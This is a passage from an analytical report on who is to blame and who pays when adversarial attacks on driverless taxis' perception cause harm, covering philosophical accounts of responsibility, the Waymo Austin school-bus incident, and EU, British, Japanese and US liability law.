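Their *ethics assurance case* has four parts. The developer states its ethical requirements, turns them into design requirements that preserve their purpose, and shows that the car meets them. After deployment, the developer monitors the car for behaviour that conflicts with the requirements and corrects it. In the woman's case, the ethical requirement might be that no resident faces greater risk than under human driving if the company can reasonably prevent it. The design requirement would be a minimum distance between depots and homes, and the evidence would include a simulated attack on parked cars.

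Menon and Alexander don't say which ethical principles to adopt, apart from respect for human rights law, and they had not tried their method on a real vehicle when they proposed it. A developer could use the method to write an impeccable case for a bad policy. Even if the document records that a company accepted a risk on other people's behalf, that doesn't mean those people consented.

A regulator could give the people exposed to the risk some influence by publishing the main assumptions before it grants a licence, including the assumed rate of attacks, and holding a hearing where residents can dispute them. The licence should also list the findings that would lead to its suspension, such as a new attack that works on the whole fleet. Otherwise the company will have to decide whether its old argument still holds just when it has the most to lose by admitting that it doesn't.

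## Who is responsible when a defence fails

Even after a company has written a careful safety case and won its licence, an attacker's patch on a stop sign can cause one of its taxis to drive past the sign and hit a cyclist. People who then ask who is responsible may mean any of four things.

People who ask who is responsible for the collision may be asking who caused it. The attacker did, by putting the patch on the sign, and the detector's error was also a cause, although nobody can sensibly blame software. They may be asking who is to blame, meaning who did something wrong without a good excuse. They may be asking whose duty it was to prevent the collision, which could have been the maker's long before anyone touched the sign. Or they may be asking who has to answer for it now, by explaining what happened, repairing the fault or compensating the cyclist.

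The person to blame for a failure and the person legally responsible for it can be different people. An engineer who ignores a known blind spot is to blame for ignoring it even if no attacker ever finds it. In Texas, the owner or permit holder is legally responsible for a driverless car's traffic offences, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, but this rule does not determine whether anyone was careless.

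### "The attacker did it"

A maker might argue that it isn't responsible for the cyclist's injuries because the attacker's free and wrongful act broke the causal link between the maker's work and the collision. It might add that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to protect people from someone else's crime.

The idea of a broken link has good support. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. The flames are about to die when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people would say the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire. Hart and Honoré conclude that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally trace the harm back to that person and no further.

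A person can be responsible for harm that someone else freely causes if they neglected a duty to guard against exactly that kind of act. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The court made the decorator pay, although the thief had acted freely. Blaming the decorator for leaving the door unlocked doesn't reduce the thief's guilt, because blame is not a fixed amount that people have to share out.

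The broken-link principle also has an odd result when applied to the maker. A teenager who puts a patch on a sign as a joke may not intend to hurt anyone, and a man in a psychotic episode may not act freely, so their acts are less likely to break the link than a calculating attacker's. The maker would then have a better excuse when the attacker is malicious than when the attacker is a foolish child, even if it had taken the same care over the defence in both cases.

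Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Anyone could predict that someone will tamper with a sign somewhere, even though nobody could have predicted that a certain sticker would appear on a certain sign that morning. If each of 3,000 taxis has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of encountering a deliberately altered sign, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one taxi encounters such a sign within a year is about 95%.

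The maker can fairly reply that there is no public record of an attack on a vehicle's perception hurting anyone on a road. That is a reason to keep precautions in proportion, but the maker can't call sign attacks a surprise, since researchers have been publishing them for years. Even when a method is new, the maker could have foreseen that some unknown method would eventually work. Its engineers can't train the detector against a method they don't know, but they have reason to keep a map check and a way to take the fleet off the road quickly.

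### A vault, a hotel lock and a hospital network

The maker's remaining claim is that it had no duty to guard against other people's wrongdoing. Strangers often have no such duty. Someone who walks past an open window, for example, does not have to stand watch over the house. But banks, hotels and hospitals can have a duty to guard against the wrongdoing of others.

A bank that leaves its vault open shares the blame with the thief if it is robbed, because its customers can no longer guard the valuables they deposited and the vault exists to prevent theft. If burglars cut through a sound vault with a tool nobody had seen before, the bank may be blameless, but it should probably still reimburse its customers.

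Hotel guests depend on locks they did not choose and cannot inspect. In 2012 the security researcher Cody Brocious showed how to open a common hotel-room lock, made by Onity, with cheap electronics. Burglars in Houston were using the method within months. The hotels had chosen the lock and could replace it, though they had not designed it. Once the flaw was public, a hotel that did nothing could not easily excuse a later burglary that exploited it.

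In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it. A hospital's duty to secure its computers is harder to define than a bank's because money and staff time spent on security are not available for treating patients. But patients could do nothing to protect the network, and some lost their appointments.

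A bank's customers can move their money and a hotel guest can sometimes go elsewhere, but the cyclist has even less control because she never dealt with the taxi company. The maker has a strong duty to protect her because it put the machine near her and earns money from it.

A better comparison for the maker is the case of a saboteur who cuts a car's brake hose. Most people would rightly not blame the carmaker for failing to armour the hose, because no maker can be expected to stop every crime. But the saboteur has to crawl under each car, while one sticker design may work on every taxi with the same software. Some protection against stickers is also fairly cheap.

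So the maker owes the cyclist reasonable precautions. If an attacker gets through, the maker is to blame only if it failed to take those precautions. In that case, it wronged her by leaving her unprotected, which is different from, and usually less serious than, setting out to endanger her.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a machine does serious harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that machines that learn would make such cases common. On Matthias's account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If a candle burns the house down in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

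This division is hard to apply to a machine that learns, because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program it to gallop and the parents did not ask it to, so he concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar view of autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered, its programmers may not have been able to predict the decision, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for deaths in war, so it is wrong to use these weapons. Matthias, however, considers it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

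A taxi's detector fits this argument only in part. It normally learns before release and then stays the same until the next update, so the maker can test the exact version that the taxi will use when it passes the cyclist. But the maker cannot find the detector's blind spots by inspecting its internal settings. Matthias also concedes, in a footnote about a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor, that the maker may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The same reasoning covers a taxi company's decisions about where to run its cars, how fast, and with what backup, because the people who make those decisions know that the detector is imperfect.

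*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, by Friedman, sorts the replies to Matthias into those that deny the gap, those that accept it calmly and those that treat it as a serious problem. Tigard (2020) denies the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can extend to new technology. The cyclist's family can demand an explanation from the company and insist on changes, even if they can't point to a guilty engineer.

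This reply works well if the worry is that nobody will answer for the harm, but less well if the worry is that nobody can be blamed. If everyone involved took proper care, it would be unfair to condemn one of them, however flexible our practices are. But a harm that is nobody's fault does not always leave a responsibility gap that needs filling. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

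In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and whoever chooses carries a heavy burden afterwards. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people that burden. This argument might apply to a taxi that detects a junction too late to avoid hitting someone. It applies poorly to the choice of a defence, because engineers and managers make that choice months in advance and have time to consult the people it affects. A careless company would also benefit most if nobody were responsible for that choice.

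### When there is an obvious villain

When an attack is malicious, there seems to be no responsibility gap, because at least one person is to blame. Unlike the robot pet's maker, the attacker knew what the patch was for and could have chosen not to use it.

The attacker may be hard to find, or may be a child. Even if the attacker is an adult who confesses, only the company can explain why the taxi relied on a single camera.

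An attacker can also distract people from what others contributed to the harm. If a driverless taxi causes harm because snow has covered a sign, investigators will ask why the taxi couldn't cope with snow. If a vandal has covered the sign, the police will look for the vandal and perhaps nobody will ask about the taxi, even though its weakness could be the same in both cases. Investigators should therefore ask what the maker would have had to explain if the same thing had happened by accident.

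The presence of an attacker affects who is responsible. A defence that works in snow may fail against an adversarial patch designed to defeat it, and a maker that prepared well for bad weather and known patches may have done nothing wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

When no attacker is in custody, blame often falls on whichever employee was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

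One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and a pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

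After Uber's test car killed the pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the braking system had been switched off and that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

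Elish does not deny that people in this position make mistakes. The Uber driver's job was to watch the road, and she was looking down. But it is unfair to treat her mistake as the full explanation when other people had more control over the car.

The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians largely escaped blame. Elish points out that the machine had given them no sign of what was wrong, and that the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. This suggests that inquiries should establish early what the operator could see, and that officials should avoid naming a culprit in the first few days.

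### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Texas, in which nobody attacked the car, shows how quickly a remote helper can end up at fault. The facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited for a reply. One of the staff, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed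 it. Nobody was hurt.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blamed the helper in its headline two days after the NTSB published its account, but the article says the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

There is a case for blaming the helper. The question was simple, the right answer was yes, and children were getting on the bus, so a wrong answer could have killed someone. But nobody outside the investigation knows how clear the picture was, how long the helper had to look at it or what training the company had given. In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. None of the seven companies that answered the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* would disclose how often helpers step in, so it is hard to judge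 how hurried the work is.

The case against Waymo is stronger. The company says its helpers only give advice, which the car's software can use or reject. If so, the software made the final decision, and it accepted bad advice about a bus the car had already stopped for. Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office reasonably says the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The office also criticises Waymo for employing helpers overseas, but that can't explain this mistake, because the helper who made it was in Michigan.

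Waymo also designed the question. A wrong "no" sent the car past children, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by a minute or so. The company could have required two helpers to agree before the car moved. If each is wrong once in a thousand times and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong once in a million. In practice they would be looking at the same video, so the gain would be smaller, but a second check would still be a small burden compared with the harm of hitting a child.

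In Waymo's favour, its car stopped and sent a query, while the drivers around it kept going. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger cars. But their drivers' conduct does not excuse Waymo, just as other people's speeding does not excuse a speeding driver.

An attacker could exploit the same arrangement. In a letter summarised in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey warned that hostile people might physically take over a remote-assistance centre abroad. But an attacker might not need to take over a centre, because altering what the camera sees could deceive both the car and the helper. The helper who typed the answer would still be the easiest to blame.

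### An owner skips an update

Suppose a maker releases a free fix for a known attack that uses a patch on a stop sign. The owner of a driverless delivery van puts off installing the fix for six weeks, and then an attacker uses that patch against the van.

The owner could be blamed because the repair was available and would have taken one night, and the pedestrians near the van could not install it themselves. A business with a technician has less excuse than a private owner. But the owner may have been told only to expect "improved performance", and updates sometimes make things worse. Yarbo's updates, for example, kept restoring a weak password on its robot mowers. The owner is clearly to blame if they ignored a plain warning for six weeks, but may not be if the notice was vague.

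The maker sold the van with the weakness and could have limited the van's speed until the owner installed the update. The maker can answer that it found the problem, fixed it and told its customers. It may also have had good reason not to force the update, because attackers would want to control a channel that can change every van overnight. That reason is weaker if a speed limit would have caused little trouble.

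Robotaxi companies usually can't blame an owner, because they own the cars. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that it updated all 3,067 affected cars in less than two weeks (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

### A new attack beats the best known defence

In another case, the maker has installed the best defence available, paid outsiders to test it and kept a map check. An attacker then invents a method that gets past all of this.

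The best case against the maker is that it knew some attack would eventually succeed and put the taxis on the road anyway, for profit. That is a serious complaint if the fleet was no safer than the drivers it replaced, or if the maker ignored an easy way to limit the damage, such as lower speeds at busy junctions. Otherwise the maker can fairly reply that it could not have trained the detector against a method that did not exist, and that people are not to blame for failing to do the impossible. The regulator that licensed the fleet can say the same, provided it asked for evidence about attacks rather than just accepting the maker's word.

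The attacker is then the only person to blame, but the maker still has to explain the failure and repair it. Whether the maker must also pay when it is not at fault is a legal question. Once it learns of the method, it has much less of an excuse if it keeps running the same taxis through the same junctions and the attack harms someone else.

### A maker weakens a defence to gain accuracy

Suppose the strongest setting of a defence would prevent 40 failures a year under attack but cause 500 on ordinary journeys. The maker chooses a weaker setting that does neither, so there are 460 fewer failures a year than there would be with the strongest setting. An attacker then injures a cyclist whom the strongest setting would have protected.

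The maker can argue that the stronger setting would have hurt more people, and that the maker would have deserved blame for choosing it. If the figures are sound and the failures are about equally serious, this answer is convincing, even to the cyclist. It is much less convincing if the figure of 40 was a guess, or if most of the 500 failures were needless stops that only annoyed passengers. A measure of "accuracy" can count both dangerous failures and harmless ones. The maker's case is also stronger if it showed the regulator its calculation before the crash, because a justification first given afterwards is hard to trust.

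Individual engineers may be less to blame than their managers. An engineer who reported the risk and was overruled has done most of what we can expect, though perhaps not everything if the danger was serious and the public did not know about it.

Waymo's recall shows that a company can weaken a safeguard without meaning to. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its signals were still active. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. Testing around school buses is an obvious precaution, even if it is hard to blame the company for every side effect of a software change. Waymo also has to account for the weeks between the first known incident, on September 22, and its decision on an urgent fix, on October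 30.

The fix may not have been enough. The Austin incident happened two months after Waymo finished installing it. In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

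### A supplier's component is the weak point

Suppose a supplier sells a detector that "resists adversarial patches" but has tested it only on stop signs. A taxi maker also relies on it to find pedestrians, and an attacker uses a patch to hide one. Tests of AdROD found a similar gap in protection between signs and people.

The supplier is to blame if it knew how narrow its tests were and let customers believe otherwise. Its best excuse is that the words "signs only" appeared in the full test report and that it had no say in how the maker used the part. The maker can complain that the supplier kept the model secret, which made independent testing difficult. But the maker chose the part, and it was the only company able to test the complete taxi. It could at least have tried a few published patches on pictures of pedestrians before relying on the detector to protect people.

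Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that nobody can easily identify who was responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people expect an account of what went wrong, and that complexity makes one harder to give. If the maker and its supplier each assumed that the other had done the testing, both are to blame. An injured pedestrian should not have to work out each company's share of the blame, so the maker should answer to her first and settle with the supplier afterwards.

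### A researcher publishes a flaw, and someone uses it

A researcher who publishes a working patch can argue, like the taxi maker, that the attacker acted freely and the researcher only provided an opportunity. If that argument doesn't automatically excuse the maker, it doesn't automatically excuse the researcher either. The important difference is that the maker could have repaired the taxis, while the researcher could only decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

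The case against the researcher is strongest when the maker was working on a repair and the publication included a file that anyone could print, and weakest when the maker had ignored private warnings for months and the publication left out the details needed for an attack. The researcher can also argue that other attackers might already have known about the flaw, and that the public warning let operators reroute their vehicles.

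The hotel locks fall in between. Brocious published his method without first warning Onity, reasoning that the company could not quickly repair millions of locks. That made a private warning less useful, but it also meant guests would be exposed for a long time. Onity offered hotels a free plug to cover the opening in the lock, but at first expected many of them to pay for the full repair. The burglars are to blame for the thefts. Brocious shares some blame for the early ones, when hotels had hardly had time to react. As the months passed, more of the blame belonged to Onity for charging for the repair and to the hotels that decided not to buy it.

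## Who pays: product liability, insurance and public funds

An attacker sticks a patch on a stop sign, and the patch defeats a driverless taxi's defence. The taxi drives past the sign and hits a pedestrian, who cannot work for a year and whose losses come to about half a million dollars. The attacker owes her compensation in every legal system discussed here, but the police never find him, so what she receives depends on where the crash happens.

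Under *fault liability*, an injured person can claim only from somebody who was careless. *Strict liability* is a duty to compensate regardless of fault. Insurers and public funds can also pay the injured person before anyone has settled who is liable. Because these rules distribute costs rather than blame, a company that did nothing wrong may still have to pay.

| Legal system | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | When she bears the loss |
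|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The maker or its insurer, once she proves her claim | The maker, perhaps with a supplier | The car was not legally defective, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Great Britain | The car's insurer | The insurer, or the maker if the car was defective | The law does not treat the car as driving itself, or the car has no insurance |
| Japan (2018 plan) | The state if a hacker took over the car, otherwise probably the owner's insurer | Mostly vehicle owners, through insurance fees | Her loss exceeds the public scheme's limit |
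| United States | Often her own health insurer, or she does | The company's insurer, if she wins | The attack was not foreseeable, or the company took reasonable care |

### European Union: was the taxi defective?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability on makers of defective products, including software. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that enter the market or go into service after December 8, 2026. Most driverless taxis already on the road stay under the old rules, although a major software update could bring a taxi under the new rules.

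The pedestrian can claim even though she neither bought nor used the taxi. A company that builds taxis for its own use counts as a manufacturer. If a supplier's defective detector caused the failure, she can claim the full amount from either the taxi company or the supplier and leave them to divide the cost.

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), she has to prove that the taxi was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. According to the preamble, the test is what the public at large may expect, and vulnerability to cyberattack can make a product defective.

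Most human drivers would stop at a stop sign with an odd sticker on it, so the claimant can reasonably argue that the public expects a taxi to stop too. Her case would be weaker if the attacker had removed the sign. The maker cannot escape liability just by publishing a warning that its camera misses some signs with stickers. The claimant still has to show more than that a better defence was on sale, because a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

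Proving a defect in a neural network could be very expensive, so Article 10 makes proof easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the taxi was defective. It also presumes a defect if the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such technology, and she does not have to explain how the system works. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

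A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could greatly help later victims of a flaw that a whole fleet shares.

Under Article 13, the maker of a defective product remains fully liable even if an attacker or other third party also caused the damage. The preamble gives the exploitation of a cybersecurity weakness as an example. A court may reduce the maker's payment if the pedestrian was also at fault, for instance because she stepped into the road without looking.

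### An attack that nobody could have discovered

A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product entered the market. Under Article 11, the maker cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software it still controls or from the lack of an update that was necessary for safety. If the maker supplied the update but the owner of a delivery van did not install it, the preamble treats the failure as outside the maker's control. The pedestrian would then have to claim against the owner and the owner's insurer.

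Under another excuse, the *development-risk defence*, a maker escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a maker cannot rely on the defence just because its engineers never read the research on adversarial patches. Under the preamble, the test also covers the whole period when the maker controlled the product, which lasts as long as it can send updates. If researchers publish an attack in 2028 that works on a taxi from 2027, the maker will struggle to use the defence for an injury in 2030.

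Much will depend on how courts describe the defect. If they describe it broadly, as a detector that can miss an altered sign, the defence should fail because researchers discovered that defect years ago. The maker has a much better argument if they describe it narrowly, as a blind spot that only one new method can exploit. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect, which may favour the narrower description.

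An attack that nobody could have foreseen may therefore leave the pedestrian without a claim against the maker. The court might decide that the taxi was not defective because the public was not entitled to expect protection from such an attack. Or it might find a defect but accept the development-risk defence.

Member states can close the second of these gaps. Article 18 lets them keep existing rules that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the new rules are proportionate and in the public interest. A rule for driverless vehicles could plausibly qualify. Article 8 also lets states compensate victims from a fund, preferably one not financed by public revenue, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

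National traffic law may protect her better than product liability does. France has a special law for road victims, and Germany makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable. In Germany she could therefore claim from the taxi company's motor insurer without proving a defect, and the insurer could then claim against the maker. German law excuses the keeper for force majeure, but tampering with road signs is probably too ordinary a danger to qualify.

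### The state of national law

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In early November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, although Germany had published its law on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by December 4, five days before the deadline.

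A directive does not by itself give people rights against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, the pedestrian would have to rely on that country's old law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive where they can. She might also be able to claim damages from the state for its delay.

Countries also differ on the development-risk defence. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Finland's draft disallows it, as the country long has. Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it, arguing that it makes insurance prices predictable and encourages innovation. The defence remains in Germany's final law because parliament changed only the rules on evidence. A pedestrian injured because of an undiscoverable flaw could therefore have a claim against the maker in Helsinki but not in Berlin, where she would depend on traffic law.

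The German change should help her prove a defect. Courts can now order third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities, to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine source code or training data without the opposing company seeing it, at least at first. This helps when the taxi maker cannot explain a failure because its supplier keeps the detector's workings secret.

### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

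In Great Britain, the taxi's insurer would have to compensate the pedestrian under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which covers people injured by an automated vehicle while it is driving itself. She would not have to prove that the taxi was defective or that anyone was careless, so she could receive full compensation even for an attack that nobody could have foreseen. The insurer could then recover the money from whoever was responsible, most likely the maker. If it could not, it would bear the loss and could spread it over future premiums.

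An owner's failure to update the software should not leave an injured third party without compensation. If an insured owner makes forbidden changes to the software, or skips an update they knew or should have known was critical for safety, the insurer can refuse to pay for the owner's own injuries. It still has to pay the third party, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner.

Channon and Marson (2021), in *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that this rule clearly covers hacking. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is "driving itself" when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A hacker who steers a car remotely is an individual in control, so an insurer could argue that the car was not driving itself. There is much less doubt when an attacker sticks a patch on a stop sign, because the car's own software still chooses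 the path and speed.

Channon and Marson think a court would probably protect the victim of a hacker too. The government said during its consultation that it expected the law to cover hacked vehicles, and courts have interpreted ordinary motor insurance broadly to protect victims. In 1964, the Court of Appeal held that compulsory cover must extend to any use of a vehicle, "be it a murderous use or a playful use". However, neither point settles how a court would interpret the 2018 Act.

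It is also unclear who pays if nobody has insured the car. Channon and Marson write that the owner is liable, but the Act applies that rule only to vehicles exempt from compulsory insurance, such as those of some public bodies. A victim of an illegally uninsured car would normally claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Its agreements assume that a driver is liable, but there may be no liable driver when a car drives itself.

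The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a fuller licensing system and keeps the insurer-first rule for vehicles the government has authorised. It should clarify which vehicles the rule covers. But its definition of autonomous travel also requires the vehicle's equipment, rather than an individual, to be in control, so the doubt about remote hacking may remain. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

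Once the insurer has paid, it may struggle to recover the money from the maker. British product liability still follows the 1985 European rules, and it is debatable whether software sent over the air counts as a product under them. The maker can also plead the development-risk defence. Eversheds Sutherland notes that the Law Commission is reviewing these rules, and that Northern Ireland must adopt the new European rules.

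### A fund for attacks on many vehicles

An insurer can easily pay for one broken leg, but it might not be able to pay for an attack that exploits a flaw in a whole fleet. Channon and Marson report that insurers were reluctant to cover mass hacking even if they could later recover the money from manufacturers. Channon and Marson propose that who pays should depend on the size of the loss rather than the number of vehicles, because one hacked lorry can do more damage than ten cars that brake suddenly.

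For smaller losses, Channon and Marson propose a new agreement between the government and the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Victims would claim from a fund financed through motor premiums, and the state would guarantee the fund. For very large losses, they consider a reinsurance pool. Insurers would pay victims and then claim anything above a set amount from the pool, and the government would lend the pool money if necessary.

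Britain already has two such pools. Pool Re began in 1993, after reinsurers stopped covering terrorism. It now covers some cyberterrorism, but only for commercial property and business interruption, so it would not pay an injured pedestrian. Flood Re began in 2016 and uses a levy on insurers to keep premiums affordable for homes at high risk of flooding. The government designed it to close after 25 years, when insurers should be able to set prices that reflect each home's risk.

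Critics say Flood Re does little to encourage owners to protect their homes and lacks an adequate plan for its closure. Channon and Marson reply that a pool for vehicles could do better, because a few makers control the software and can reduce risk far more easily than thousands of homeowners can. They would require insurers to lower premiums for cars with effective security.

Channon and Marson's argument for a reinsurance pool is stronger than their argument for the smaller fund. With a pool, the insurer pays first and can still pursue the maker, so the maker has a reason to prevent attacks. They present the fund partly as a way to spare makers and insurers a heavy burden. If the fund never recovered money from a careless maker, other motorists would pay for the maker's carelessness. The fund could pay the pedestrian immediately and still have a right to recover its costs.

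### Japan: a hacked car as a stolen car

In 2018, an expert panel of Japan's transport ministry proposed that owners should normally be liable for accidents caused by their self-driving vehicles. This would let victims receive compensation without first proving a defect, and the insurer could later claim from the maker. The panel made an exception for hacking, which it compared to theft. The Jakarta Post reports that the government would compensate victims of hacked vehicles using part of the compulsory insurance fees, but an owner who had neglected the vehicle's security would be liable.

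A hacker taking over a car's controls is much like a thief stealing a locked car, because in both cases a careful owner loses control through no fault of their own. The comparison fits a stop sign altered with a patch less well, because nobody has taken the taxi from its owner. The pedestrian would probably claim from the taxi company's insurer under the ordinary rule.

The exception for neglected security could leave victims unpaid if the state and the insurer each expected the other to pay. In a disputed case, the state should pay first and then recover the money from the owner if necessary. Even then, the public scheme pays only up to the limits of compulsory insurance, so a badly injured victim could still bear much of the loss. The limit for a death is 30 million yen, well below half a million dollars.

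The panel intended its plan for roughly 2020 to 2025, and only for vehicles that drive themselves under certain conditions, such as on motorways. It left open whether owners should also be liable for vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere.

### United States: could the company have foreseen the attack?

In the United States, compensation depends mainly on state law. The pedestrian could sue for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care, or claim that the taxi was defective. Covington's *Insurance for autonomous vehicles* (2023) calls the present system a somewhat awkward fit, because fault in car accidents has traditionally meant a human driver's fault. If the pedestrian has health insurance, her insurer often pays her medical bills until the case ends.

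State insurance rules can help. New York's compulsory no-fault insurance pays basic losses of up to $50,000 whoever caused the accident, but that would cover only a tenth of the pedestrian's loss. California requires companies that test or deploy driverless cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. This ensures that money is available, but the pedestrian still has to establish liability.

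*Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), a RAND report, examined this problem through scenarios in which hackers demanded ransoms, steered a car into a military jet and manipulated traffic lights. It concluded that existing law could probably handle small and medium attacks. Makers, suppliers and distributors might all be liable, as might an owner who rejected an important security update. A city might also be liable for poor road maintenance, though its legal immunity varies by state. In the pedestrian's case, it would matter whether the city had known about the patch on the sign for weeks and left it there.

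Because the immediate harm comes from someone else's crime, the company's liability depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the attack. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to ask whether anyone knew of earlier attacks that used the same weakness. The first victim of a new method may therefore lose a case that later victims would win by pointing to the earlier attacks. This test might also discourage companies from looking for weaknesses, since a record of what they found could count against them in court.

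Abungu (2026) wants courts to relax the foreseeability requirement when autonomous AI agents injure people. A developer that chooses an opaque design makes surprising behaviour more likely, so Abungu argues that it should not escape liability because the behaviour was surprising. The proposal's most urgent reform would replace detailed arguments about whether a company owed a duty with clear rules that favour victims. An injured pedestrian would still have to prove her injury and its cause, but she would have a better chance of reaching a jury.

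US law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes as unusual activities that create a high risk even when people take reasonable care. Operating a driverless taxi that is safer than a human driver would probably not qualify, because its ordinary risk would not be high.

There appears to be no federal compensation scheme for attacks on driverless cars. Winkelman and colleagues warn that a very large attack could bankrupt companies and cause losses greater than insurers can pay. They suggest that the government could act as a reinsurer, as it has for terrorism since the attacks of September 11, 2001. That programme would be of limited use, because Congress removed commercial car insurance from it in 2005.

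### A negligence calculation with an unknown probability

Widen (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that American courts often treat negligence as a question of cost. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The idea comes from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose. If *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the loss, omitting the precaution is negligent when

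*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose checking the camera against a map would cost the taxi company $600,000 a year. Without the check, there is a probability *P* each year that a patched sign causes an accident costing $10 million. The check would prevent nine in ten of these accidents, so it would save 0.9 × *P* × $10 million a year on average. Omitting the check is negligent if *P* is 10%, because the saving would be $900,000, but reasonable if *P* is 1%, because the saving would be only $90,000. The saving equals the cost of the check when *P* is about 6.7%.

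The company has operated for five years without such an accident. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any yearly probability from zero to about 45%. If the pedestrian's expert argues for 10% and the company's expert for 1%, the jury has no good way to choose between them.

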